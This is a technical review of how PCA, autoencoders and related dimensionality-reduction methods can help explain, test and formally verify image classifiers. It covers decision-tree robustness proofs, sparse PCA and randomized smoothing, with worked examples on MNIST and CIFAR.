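# Dimensionality reduction as an aid to explaining, testing and formally verifying learned classifiers

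## How dimensionality reduction works and what it is asked to do for classifiers

Dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods that replace a long list of numbers with a shorter one while keeping most of the information. Scientists use these methods to plot data, store it compactly and filter out noise. A newer use, in machine learning, is to help analyze classifiers, which are programs that have learned from examples to sort inputs into classes. Each input to a classifier often consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and people who want to explain its decisions, test it or prove something about it would much rather work with ten or fifty.

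Whether dimensionality reduction methods can help explain, test or verify a classifier depends on several largely unrelated assumptions. A method can compress the data very well and still not help with the classifier.

### From pixels to a class

MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits and the standard small test case, stores each image as a 28 × 28 grid of grey values, or 784 numbers. A digit classifier is a function f that takes these 784 numbers and returns one of ten classes. A neural network classifier usually computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020, *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*). The hidden layers between the input and the scores each produce a list of intermediate numbers, called activations.

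Almost no list of 784 grey values forms an image of a digit, and values picked at random look like television static. Real digits differ in comparatively few ways, such as which numeral is written, its slant and the thickness of the pen, and varying any of these changes many pixels together. Under the data-manifold hypothesis, which generalizes this observation, natural data lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The hypothesis is empirical and rather loose, since it doesn't specify how many dimensions the surface has or how sharply it bends.

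*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives an example where the answer is known. Three cameras film a ball bouncing on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every instant yields six numbers, and ten minutes at 120 frames a second yield 72,000 such lists. The ball only moves back and forth along a line, so one number per instant would be enough if the experimenter knew which one to record.

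### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that line, or its counterpart in more dimensions. For n inputs of p numbers each, it goes as follows.

1. Centre the data: compute the average input μ and subtract it from every input.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S, a table of p rows and p columns. The entry in row i, column j is the average product of the centred i-th and j-th values, so the diagonal holds the variance of each variable. For digit images S is 784 × 784.
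3. Find the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions a that satisfy Sa = λa for some single number λ, the eigenvalue. Sort them from the largest λ to the smallest. These perpendicular directions are the principal components.
4. Keep the first k of them, as the columns of a matrix A.
5. Project: the encoder E(x) = Aᵀ(x − μ) turns p numbers into k. The space of these short descriptions is the latent space.
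6. Reconstruct: the decoder D(z) = μ + Az turns k numbers back into a full input. The distance between x and D(E(x)) is the reconstruction error.

In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) trace the method to Pearson and Hotelling and show why it uses eigenvectors. The variance of the data along a unit vector a is aᵀSa, where S is the covariance matrix. Maximizing this variance over unit vectors gives the equation Sa = λa, and the variance along the solution is λ. The sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all p is therefore the share of the variance that the first k components keep. No other k-dimensional subspace has a smaller total squared reconstruction error than the one these components span. The choice of k is a matter of custom; Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common but subjective cut-off. They also warn that changing the units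 of one variable changes the components, so analysts often rescale variables measured in different units.

PCA works well in their example, which uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%, so two numbers per tooth keep over 95% of it. The first component gives all nine measurements weights of the same sign and is easy to interpret as overall size. The second contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. Plotted on these two axes, the teeth form a compact cluster, probably one species, and a broader group that seems to belong to a related animal.

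### When the class lies in what was dropped

The reduction may not always work this well. For example, inputs might consist of two numbers, x1 and x2, with mean zero and a covariance matrix whose rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5). The matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 5 + 4 = 9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 5 − 4 = 1. The first component therefore keeps 9/10, or 90%, of the variance, so by the customary standard one number is enough to represent each input.

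Now let the class be the sign of x1 − x2, so the input (3, 1) is positive and (1, 3) is negative. Projecting either input onto the first component and reconstructing it gives (2, 2), so no classifier that uses only the projection can separate them. If the data follow a normal distribution, the two components are independent. The number that PCA kept then carries no information about the class, and the best classifier that uses only this number is right half the time.

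PCA has worked as designed here, but its design takes no account of classes. Shlens lists among the method's assumptions that large variances mark important structure, and he calls this a "strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption".

*Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification* (Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues, 2017) tested PCA on simulated data with 100 training points in 1,000 dimensions, reduced to three before classification. PCA was close to optimal when the class averages differed along the direction of greatest variance. It did worse when they differed at right angles to that direction, and worse again after the data were randomly rotated. The paper proposes a method that uses the class labels, which PCA ignores. It computes the average of each class and keeps the difference between the averages as one of the directions. In the two-variable example, that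 difference points along (1, −1), the direction that PCA discards. On real images of the digits 3, 7 and 8, the method reduced each image from 784 numbers to two and still left three distinct clusters.

Photographs are harder to reduce without losing information that a classifier needs. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) ran an experiment similar to the two-variable example on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They projected every image onto the top principal components, enough to explain 90% of the pixel variance, and trained and tested a neural network on the result. It reached 45% accuracy. A network that received only the bottom components, with 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets of components overlap.) Much of the information that distinguishes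 one kind of object from another is apparently in the low-variance components.

In the same paper, Balestriero and LeCun derived a measure of how well the best directions for reconstruction serve classification and computed it on seven datasets. The two goals agreed closely for images without a background, even with a latent space a fifth the size of the input. They agreed less for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but fewer classes, and on TinyImageNet the agreement rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions kept. Success with compressed handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence about compressed photographs, because the digits have a blank background and only ten classes.

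### Encoders and decoders that bend

A second limitation of PCA is that it finds only flat subspaces. Shlens gives the example of a rider on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends on a single angle. Because the positions form a circle, no straight line can follow them. If the rider is equally often at every angle, one principal component keeps only half the variance.

An autoencoder removes the restriction. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder E that compresses the input and a decoder D that reconstructs it, trained together to minimize the average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖² over the data. Since the networks can compute curved functions, the latent space can follow a curved surface. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with a rolled-up sheet, where an autoencoder can describe each point with two numbers, roughly its position on the unrolled sheet. The approach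 drew wide attention with *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006), which introduced a way to find good initial weights for deep autoencoders and reported codes that worked much better than those of PCA. One of its encoders reduced digit images from 784 numbers to two, through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units.

*Autoencoders* (2020), a survey, treats the autoencoder as a generalization of PCA from flat subspaces to curved ones. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the proof, for a latent space of one number, that if the encoder and decoder are linear, the best weights point along a leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, whatever the distribution of the data. The paper then constructs data with a second hidden direction about which the covariance contains no useful information, so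 a linear autoencoder misses it, but a non-linear one can learn it.

PCA's eigenvalues show how much variance each dropped direction would have contributed. *PCAE* (2026) points out that a non-linear autoencoder, though more powerful, has no such table, because the leftover variance does not divide up among perpendicular directions in the input space. Training also does not single out particular latent axes. Even in a linear autoencoder, one can mix the k latent numbers in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing any reconstruction. Low reconstruction error is not a reliable sign of a useful latent space either. Balestriero and LeCun found autoencoders with the same reconstruction error whose features gave anything from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs.

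Two other methods can also generate new inputs. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a small cloud of latent points, and its training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that pulls these clouds towards a standard normal distribution. Decoding a point drawn from that distribution should then produce a plausible new input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a decoder, called the generator, but in its basic form no encoder. The generator turns random latent points into images, a second network learns to distinguish these from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. To find the latent point for a given real image, researchers must train an additional network or run a search, and Buzhinsky and colleagues note that good results take considerable effort at high resolution.

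Random projection, by contrast, multiplies the input by a random matrix and involves no learning. If k is large enough, this roughly preserves the distances between data points with high probability.

### What a proof about a classifier has to cover

Formal verification of a classifier is a mathematical proof that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the general procedure, which engineers have long applied to circuits and software. A verifier receives a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property. It answers yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample. (Their own use of the term is broader and takes in some kinds of simulation.)

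The property to be proved is hard to specify, because nobody can write down a formula for what makes an image a 3. Most work on classifiers instead proves a more modest property, robustness. A classifier f is robust within ε at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ can measure the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), and a robustness claim means little without a stated norm. An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of x that changes the prediction. A certified region is the set of inputs around x for which someone has proved that the prediction stays the same.

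A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A method that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Testing on samples can find a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove the property.

Seshia and two colleagues named five challenges in verifying systems that learn: modelling the environment, specifying the property, modelling the learned component, building fast enough computational engines, and designing systems to be correct from the outset. They later listed the high-dimensional input space as an obstacle to modelling learned components. A colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has over four million digits.

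Even for the digit classifier, letting each pixel of one image stay as it is, go up one grey level or go down one gives 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, about 10³⁷⁴. The same three choices for ten latent numbers give 59,049 cases, which a laptop can check quickly. This comparison overstates the benefit of compression, because practical verifiers reason about whole sets of inputs instead of checking them one at a time, and because the size of the network is a separate difficulty that a shorter input may not reduce. Still, it shows why compression is attractive. Seshia and colleagues called for ways to abstract learned components into forms that verifiers can handle, and a good short description of the input is an obvious candidate.

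Buzhinsky and colleagues wanted to get closer to the specification people actually have in mind, that the network should output "3" for every image of a 3. A well-trained decoder for 3s also gives an approximate mathematical description of that set of images, which a ball of radius ε around one example cannot do.

### The four premises

The case for compression, then, needs the following to be true.

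1. The data vary along few directions, straight or curved.
2. The directions kept carry what the classifier needs.
3. A result about the compressed model holds for the model in use.
4. The directions kept mean something to a person.

None of these premises implies the next. The two-variable example satisfies the premise about few directions but not the one about what the classifier needs. The fossil teeth satisfy both, and a zoologist would accept "size" and "shape" as names for their axes, but the mathematics of PCA did not guarantee that the axes would have those meanings. An autoencoder's axes can be arbitrary mixtures that no one can name, but this does not weaken a proof that uses them.

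The uses differ in what they demand. An explanation is worthless if the reader cannot tell what its terms refer to, so it needs meaningful directions. A proof can do without them, but it stands or falls with the transfer to the model in use. Testing asks for least: if someone decodes a latent point, shows the image to the unmodified classifier and gets a wrong answer, the error is real, however poor the latent space may be in other respects. (It does have to be clear what the right answer was.)

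### Where the compression sits

Whether a result transfers depends mostly on where in the system the compression happens.

Dimensionality reduction can be part of the classifier, so that the model in use computes g(E(x)), where E is the encoder and g is a classifier on the latent space. A proof about g is then a proof about part of the real system, and for PCA a theorem extends robustness in the latent space to the full input space. This design may reduce accuracy, because g cannot use the information that E discards. In the two-variable example, a classifier with PCA built in would be perfectly robust to any change along (1, −1) and therefore could do no better than chance, so robustness alone does not make a classifier good.

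In a decoder-only analysis, the analyst leaves the classifier f unchanged, places a decoder D in front of it, and studies f(D(z)), a function of k numbers. Buzhinsky and colleagues measure robustness this way. The results apply to the real classifier, but only on the decoder's range, the set of full inputs it can produce. Real images generally lie at least slightly outside that range. Some researchers have also suggested that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If they are right, a decoder that follows the manifold closely will exclude the inputs that first raised concerns about robustness, though Buzhinsky and colleagues cite several demonstrations that natural-looking inputs can also fool classifiers.

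Finally, researchers can compress the hidden layers instead of the input. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP do this to visualize activations. To simplify the network itself, researchers can project a layer's thousands of activations onto a few principal components, reconstruct the layer from those components and run the rest of the network on the reconstruction. The result is a simplified proxy, a second model that they analyze in place of the original. Conclusions about the proxy apply to the original only to the extent that the proxy is faithful, meaning that it behaves like the original. A proxy that keeps most of the variance in the activations may still be unfaithful, because the later layers may depend on a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

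## Proving robustness when PCA is part of the classifier

In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) aimed to prove that small MNIST classifiers are robust, using a method that becomes impractical on 784 inputs for all but the smallest networks. They tried PCA in two ways. One was to leave the classifier unchanged and use PCA to guide a search for errors, which can help find errors but cannot prove that there are none. The other was to make PCA part of the classifier. This allows proofs that cover all 784 pixels, but they apply to the changed classifier, which is usually less accurate than the original.

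### A network rewritten as a decision tree

The method applies to networks whose only non-linear step is the ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. All other steps are affine, meaning they are weighted sums plus constants. If the sign of each ReLU's input is known, the whole network reduces to a single affine function.

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, use this fact to convert a network into a decision tree. They send a formula through the network instead of a number. At each ReLU, the path splits on whether the formula is at least zero, which is a linear inequality in the original inputs because the formula is affine in them. Each path ends in a leaf with the affine function that the network computes for all inputs that take this path.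 Merging identical branches gives a typed affine decision structure (TADS), which has exactly the same output as the network for every input. "Typed" refers to the fixed number of inputs and outputs.

The running example is the function |x − y|, which a network can compute with two ReLUs as max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x). For the input (1, 0), the ReLUs receive 1 and −1 and output 1 and 0, so the network outputs 1. If x and y are kept as variables, the first ReLU gives the test x − y ≥ 0 and the second gives y − x ≥ 0. Two tests have four combinations of answers, but these two cannot both fail, and both hold only when x = y, where the output is zero. A decision tree therefore needs only one test and two leaves, x − y and y − x.

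To check robustness, Nolte and colleagues first attach a second tree that compares the class scores and returns the highest-scoring class. They then restrict the tree to inputs in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than ε. These inputs form a 784-dimensional cube bounded by linear inequalities, which can be added to the tree as tests. Finally, they delete every path that no input in the cube can take. If all remaining leaves give the same class, the classifier is robust within ε at this image. Otherwise, the tests leading to each leaf with another class define a region of adversarial examples.

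This is more than most verifiers offer, since they usually stop at a single counterexample. Nolte and colleagues suggest that developers could use the regions to debug a network or generate new training images. However, the tree can get very large, because every ReLU can split a path in two. With 50 ReLUs, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of on and off. Many of these combinations are contradictory and drop out, but in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. Nolte and colleagues concede that their trees don't scale as well as the leading verifiers.

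### Four set-ups

Let f be a trained classifier, x a test image, p₁, …, pₖ the first k principal components, E the PCA encoder and D the PCA decoder. The study compares four set-ups:

1. **Full verification.** Build the tree for f and examine it on the whole cube around x.
2. **PCA-guided search.** Keep f, but examine only those images in the cube that have the form x + w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ.
3. **Added PCA.** Put the encoder and decoder in front of f, so that the classifier in use becomes f(D(E(x))).
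4. **Retraining.** Train a new network g on the k PCA coordinates, so that the classifier in use becomes g(E(x)).

PCA-guided search is a decoder-only analysis, except that the search space passes through x rather than the average image. Any adversarial example it finds lies in the cube and fools the real classifier. But with k = 6, the search covers only a six-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional cube.

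An example with four pixels shows what the search can miss. Suppose that k = 1 and the only component is (½, ½, ½, ½), so the search can only brighten or darken all pixels together. Let f output whether pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2, and let the image be (0.50, 0.46, 0.50, 0.50). Changing all pixels equally keeps the difference between pixels 1 and 2 at 0.04, so the search finds no error for any ε. Yet darkening pixel 1 by 0.03 and brightening pixel 2 by 0.03 reverses the answer. A more thorough search would not have found this image, because it lies outside the search space.

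The same limitation applies to pictures of a network's behaviour in a plane. Schlüter's (2025) dissertation *Towards Formal Explainability*, which develops these trees further, uses two-dimensional slices to draw a network's exact decision boundaries. An adversarial example just outside the plane does not appear in such a drawing.

Added PCA makes the classifier robust against the four-pixel attack. Darkening one pixel and brightening another by the same amount does not change the PCA coordinate, so f(D(E(x))) gives the same answer as before. However, the modified classifier can no longer compare the two pixels, because the difference between them is the same in every reconstruction as in the average image.

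With both added PCA and retraining, a change to the image can affect the prediction only through the k coordinates, so a proof in k dimensions can cover all 784 pixels. Such a proof requires knowing how far the coordinates can move when no pixel changes by more than ε.

### How far the coordinates can move

Let y be an image in the cube around x. The encoder subtracts the same average from both images, so the i-th coordinate changes by the inner product of pᵢ and y − x. This is a sum over the pixels, in which each pixel's change is multiplied by the corresponding entry of pᵢ. No pixel changes by more than ε, so the absolute value of the sum is at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of pᵢ. That second factor is the ℓ1 norm of the component, written ‖pᵢ‖₁:

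|E(y)ᵢ − E(x)ᵢ| ≤ ε‖pᵢ‖₁.

The bound is tight for each coordinate. Coordinate i reaches it when every pixel moves by ε, up where the entry of pᵢ is positive and down where it is negative.

Principal components have Euclidean length one, so with n pixels their ℓ1 norm is at most √n. A component reaches this limit when all its entries have the same size. With n = 4, the component (½, ½, ½, ½) has ℓ1 norm 2, and brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image's coordinate along it by 0.2. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the limit is 28, and changing each pixel by at most ε moves each PCA coordinate by at most 28ε.

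The robustness theorem follows. Let δ = ε · maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁, and suppose we have proved that the predicted class is the same everywhere in the box of latent points whose coordinates differ from those of E(x) by at most δ. For every image y in the cube, E(y) lies in this box, so y has the same predicted class as x. The classifier with PCA built in is therefore robust within ε at x.

The printed theorem gives δ = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁ without the factor ε, which would require the same box for every ε. The lemma before it and the conversion in the experiments both include the factor, so the omission is a misprint and doesn't affect the argument.

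The large factor comes from measuring the change separately for each pixel. PCA never increases the Euclidean distance between two images, because its components are perpendicular and have length one. The encoder maps a Euclidean ball of radius ε around an image onto a ball of radius ε in the latent space, so the conversion is exact for this norm. However, trees with linear tests cannot represent such a ball exactly, and probabilistic certificates, which rely on random noise, suit it better.

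### Why a failure in the box may not count

The theorem guarantees that the classifier is robust in the cube if the class is constant in the box. The classifier may still be robust if the class changes somewhere in the box, because the box contains points that no image in the cube maps to.

Suppose the four-pixel example has a second component, (½, ½, −½, −½), and ε = 0.1. Its ℓ1 norm is also 2, so the box allows each coordinate to move by up to 0.2. Raising the first coordinate by 0.2 requires all four pixels to rise by 0.1, but raising the second by 0.2 requires pixels 3 and 4 to fall by 0.1 while pixels 1 and 2 rise by 0.1, so the two cannot happen together. The reachable points form a diamond with half the area of the box, in which the absolute values of the two movements add up to at most 0.2. To reach the corner (0.2, 0.2), an attacker would have to raise pixels 1 and 2 by 0.2 each,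 twice the permitted change.

In general, the reachable set is a polytope inside the box. Using the polytope for the proof is feasible in two dimensions, where it has at most 2 × 784 = 1,568 sides, but in six dimensions it can have almost five trillion faces. The six-dimensional box has only twelve faces, which makes it far more convenient, although it is larger than the reachable set.

If the classifier gives another class to a latent point in the box, it also gives that class to some full list of 784 numbers, because every latent point in the box is the encoding of at least one such list. Moving x along the components produces one, although some of its numbers may fall outside the permitted range of grey values. The failure does not show whether a change of at most ε per pixel can lead to such a point. A linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, could settle this for each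 failing leaf by searching for a suitable change to the 784 pixels. Without this check, the conversion from box to cube is sound but not complete.

### What the experiments found

Nolte and colleagues trained tiny networks, with five layers of ten neurons each, for five epochs (passes through the training images). The accuracy figures below are for networks trained on PCA coordinates, except in the last row.

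| Numbers per image | Test accuracy | Nodes in the tree for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | about 74% | about 4,600 |
| about a tenth of 784 | about 90% | not reported |
| 784, without PCA | 91% | not reported |

Reducing each input from 784 numbers to six raises the error rate from 9% to 26%. With two numbers, the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

Retraining gives much better accuracy than added PCA when k is small. A plausible reason is that the original network learned from sharp images and now receives blurred reconstructions, whereas a retrained network learns from the coordinates it will receive. Retraining also simplifies the model. The decoder and the old network's first layer, before its ReLU, are both affine, so a single affine layer can replace them. With ten neurons and k = 6, that layer has 60 weights, compared with 7,840 in a network that reads all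 the pixels. The argument from box to cube is the same for retraining and added PCA.

The study's worked example uses the two-dimensional classifier and an image of a 9 that it classifies correctly. Nolte and colleagues built the tree for a box of radius 0.3 around the image's two coordinates. A plot of the tree shows a region of misclassified points close to the image. From this region they generated an adversarial example that looks almost identical to the original, but the classifier classifies it as a 5.

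They then converted the radius to pixels. The largest ℓ1 norm among the first six components is about 20, and 0.3/20 = 0.015, or roughly four grey levels out of 255. A successful proof with radius 0.3 would therefore have certified robustness to changes of up to 0.015 per pixel. The example instead disproves robustness in the box. This leaves open whether the classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.015 per pixel, because changes that small may not reach the misclassified points.

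For the six-dimensional classifier, Nolte and colleagues report the size of the tree but not whether the image, a handwritten 1, passed the test. They also don't report what share of test images their method can certify, so the study shows that such proofs are possible but not how often they succeed.

The growth from 51 nodes to 4,600 is to be expected, though the comparison is rough because the two trees belong to different images. Nolte and colleagues attribute the difficulty of full verification to the number of inputs, and argue that the volume of the cube is proportional to ε⁷⁸⁴. This isn't convincing, because for small ε that volume is practically zero. The size of the tree depends on how many of the network's linear regions the cube overlaps. Ten neurons in the first layer can divide a plane into at most 56 regions, a six-dimensional space into at most 848, and a space of ten or more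 dimensions into at most 1,024.

A network whose first layer has ten neurons in effect already compresses its input to ten numbers, so by this count, reducing the input from 784 numbers to 78 does not lower the worst case. Each step does take less computation, because the box has 156 faces instead of the cube's 1,568 and the check for impossible paths involves fewer variables. But the exponential part of the computation shrinks only when k is smaller than the width of the first layer, and in these experiments accuracy drops most at those values of k.

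The study therefore reports no manageable tree for an accurate classifier. It gives no tree for the classifier with about 90% accuracy, and its largest reported tree belongs to a classifier that gets a quarter of the digits wrong. Later software from the group works at a similar scale. The tree-building library *affinitree 0.20.1*, by Schlüter, Feider and Nolte, includes a pre-trained digit network for testing, which takes seven principal components as input and has three hidden layers of five neurons.

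### Is it legitimate to change the classifier?

Nolte and colleagues argue that neural networks can be modified for verification, which traditionally takes the system as given. In their view, networks have "no intrinsic merit beyond their predictive accuracy". They are trained heuristically, so nothing of value is lost if a modified network predicts about as well. Modification will often be necessary, they add, because networks with many inputs tend not to be robust, which leaves no robustness to prove.

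This argument is strong for a developer who has not yet released a classifier. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights would also produce a different classifier, and nobody would object. If one candidate comes with a proof, it makes sense to choose it. The approach also fits the call by Seshia and his colleagues to design learning systems for correctness from the start.

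The case for making PCA part of the classifier is much weaker for anyone assessing a classifier already in use. An auditor who certifies g(E(x)) learns nothing about f, and neither does an investigator who wants to know why f made a particular mistake. Unless the owner agrees to replace f, only full verification and PCA-guided search apply to it, and PCA-guided search cannot produce a proof.

Even for the developer, similar accuracy is weak evidence that two classifiers are interchangeable. One with 91% accuracy and one with 90% could disagree on as many as 19% of the test images if they never made a mistake on the same image. PCA also selects directions by variance, so it is likely to remove a feature that matters for a few unusual images early on, and this would barely change average accuracy. In principle, the exact trees could be used to check for such differences, since Schlüter and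 colleagues show how to subtract one tree from another to find where two networks differ. But comparing f with its replacement this way would require the full tree for f, and the replacement was only necessary because that tree was too large.

If changes of size ε leave every digit recognizable, a classifier should ignore them. But it can also ignore them because it has discarded information it needs, as in the two-variable example. Certified robustness therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

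### Sparse components and photographs

The conversion from pixels to coordinates has a factor of 20 because the components of ordinary PCA usually spread over many pixels. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) instead use sparse PCA, which forces most entries of each component to zero. On MNIST they kept about 5% of the entries, or some 39 pixels per component. A component of length one with 39 non-zero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √39, or about 6. With such components, a proof for a box of radius 0.3 would certify a change of about 0.05 per pixel, three times as much as in the Dortmund example.

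Steunou and colleagues derive certificates without using a box, for the case in which the classifier after the encoder is linear. With two classes, the sign of a score u · E(x) + b determines the class. If A is the matrix with the components as its columns, a change of at most ε per pixel can change the score by at most ε‖Au‖₁. The prediction is safe if the score is further from zero than this. With more than two classes, the same test applies to the difference between the winning class's score and each of the others.

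This certificate is exact, whereas the box overestimates how much the score can change. In the four-pixel example with two components, let the score be the sum of the two coordinates, so u = (1, 1). Then Au = (1, 1, 0, 0), and with ε = 0.1 the score can change by at most 0.2. The box allows each coordinate to change by 0.2 independently, so it allows the score to change by 0.4. The exact calculation is possible because a linear classifier after a linear encoder is a linear classifier on the pixels, and robustness is easy to compute for any linear classifier, with or without PCA. Sparse PCA helps by making ‖Au‖₁ smaller, which enlarges the certified region provided that the scores don't also move closer to zero.

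For non-linear classifiers, the paper gives only a conservative general bound on how fast the output can change, and its experiments measure accuracy under attack. Steunou and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons on 100 to 200 components. In one MNIST experiment, they used a single calculation to estimate which direction of change in each pixel would do the most harm, then changed every pixel by 0.1 in that direction. Accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. When the change was 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Stronger attacks, which repeat the calculation many times, widened the gap. Like any test on samples, these attacks give only an upper limit on robustness.

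The theory explains sparse PCA's advantage only when ε limits the change to each pixel. Steunou and colleagues claim that sparsity also enlarges the certified region in Euclidean distance, but this does not follow from their definitions. With ordinary PCA, ‖Au‖₂ equals the length of u because the components are perpendicular. Sparse components of length one need not be perpendicular, so the general bound on ‖Au‖₂ can only stay the same or get worse. In the experiments on MNIST, the two methods performed similarly for small Euclidean changes, and sparse PCA did better for larger ones.

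Steunou and colleagues also tested a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. They used only the airplanes and frogs and converted them to greyscale, which leaves two classes and 1,024 numbers per image. Accuracy was lower than on MNIST, and it again declined more slowly under attack with sparse PCA. For both kinds of PCA, keeping more components improved accuracy on unaltered photographs but slightly reduced robustness. The paper reports no certified accuracy for the networks that take 100 components as input and have a layer of 256 neurons, which are far larger than the network with six inputs and ten neurons for which Nolte and colleagues report a tree.

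## Randomized smoothing in a compressed space

Exact proofs with decision trees work only for networks with a few dozen neurons. Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, because it only requires running the network many times on noisy copies of an input. However, its guarantee applies to an averaged version of the classifier and holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, instead of with certainty.

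*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) adds PCA to randomized smoothing and obtains certified regions hundreds of orders of magnitude larger in volume than earlier ones. Most of the gain lies in directions that the classifier ignores, and the smallest change that might alter the prediction is about as small as before.

### Voting under noise

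To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It runs the original classifier f on the noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can move x without changing the class g returns.

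Suppose f assigns class A to a share q of all possible noisy copies, with q above one half. An attacker who moves x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share can drop. The drop is greatest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that direction the noise follows a bell curve, so the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(q) from x, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. After the move the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than

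R = σΦ⁻¹(q).

With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The certified region is the Euclidean ball of this radius around x. The bound does not depend on the architecture of f, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives as the reason smoothing can be applied to any classifier.

Nobody can calculate q exactly for a large network, so certification relies on sampling. The usual procedure, which *RRISE* (2026) describes, replaces q with a lower confidence limit computed from the votes. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive class A, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that q is at least 0.99993, which caps R at 3.8σ. The sampling must be repeated for every new input. If the votes are too evenly split, the method abstains.

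More noise gives a larger radius for the same q, but it also makes images harder to recognize. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) found that the accuracy of ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 81% at σ = 0.25 to 49% at σ = 1. The average certified radius rose from 0.47 at σ = 0.25 to 0.56 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.53 at σ = 1.

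### Radius and volume in high dimensions

The formula for R does not contain d, the number of values in the input, so for a given σ and q the certified Euclidean radius is the same in ten dimensions as in ten thousand. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*.

Dimension does matter if the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately. A change of ε in every one of d numbers has Euclidean length ε√d, so a radius of R guarantees robustness only to changes of up to R/√d per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.009 per pixel, or about two grey levels out of 255. Kumar and colleagues proved that this dependence on d holds for a broad class of noise distributions. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing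 Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the noise needed for a fixed per-pixel guarantee grows with d until it obscures the image.

Some papers claim that the Euclidean radius shrinks too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an upper bound on it as falling in proportion to 1/√d. But the bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share q of the noise, and for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ this radius grows in proportion to √d, so the dependence on d cancels. The bound falls only if σ shrinks as d grows, as in the paper's plot, where σ = 1/√d.

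The volume of the ball, on the other hand, collapses. In d dimensions it is

V = π^(d/2) Rᵈ / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ(d/2 + 1) equals the factorial of d/2 when d is even. A ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of 0.79 in two dimensions, 0.0025 in ten and about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ in 3,072. The cube of all possible images has volume 1 in any number of dimensions, so the ball covers a vanishing share of it.

### PCA as a defence without proof

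Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) had already tested projection as a practical defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They used PCA to reduce data on handwritten digits and human activities, retrained support vector machines and neural networks on the reduced data, then attacked them with full knowledge of the defence. Successful attacks needed changes up to five times as large as without the defence, and for changes of a fixed size, the attacker's success rate fell by a factor of 2 to 50. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually dropped by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

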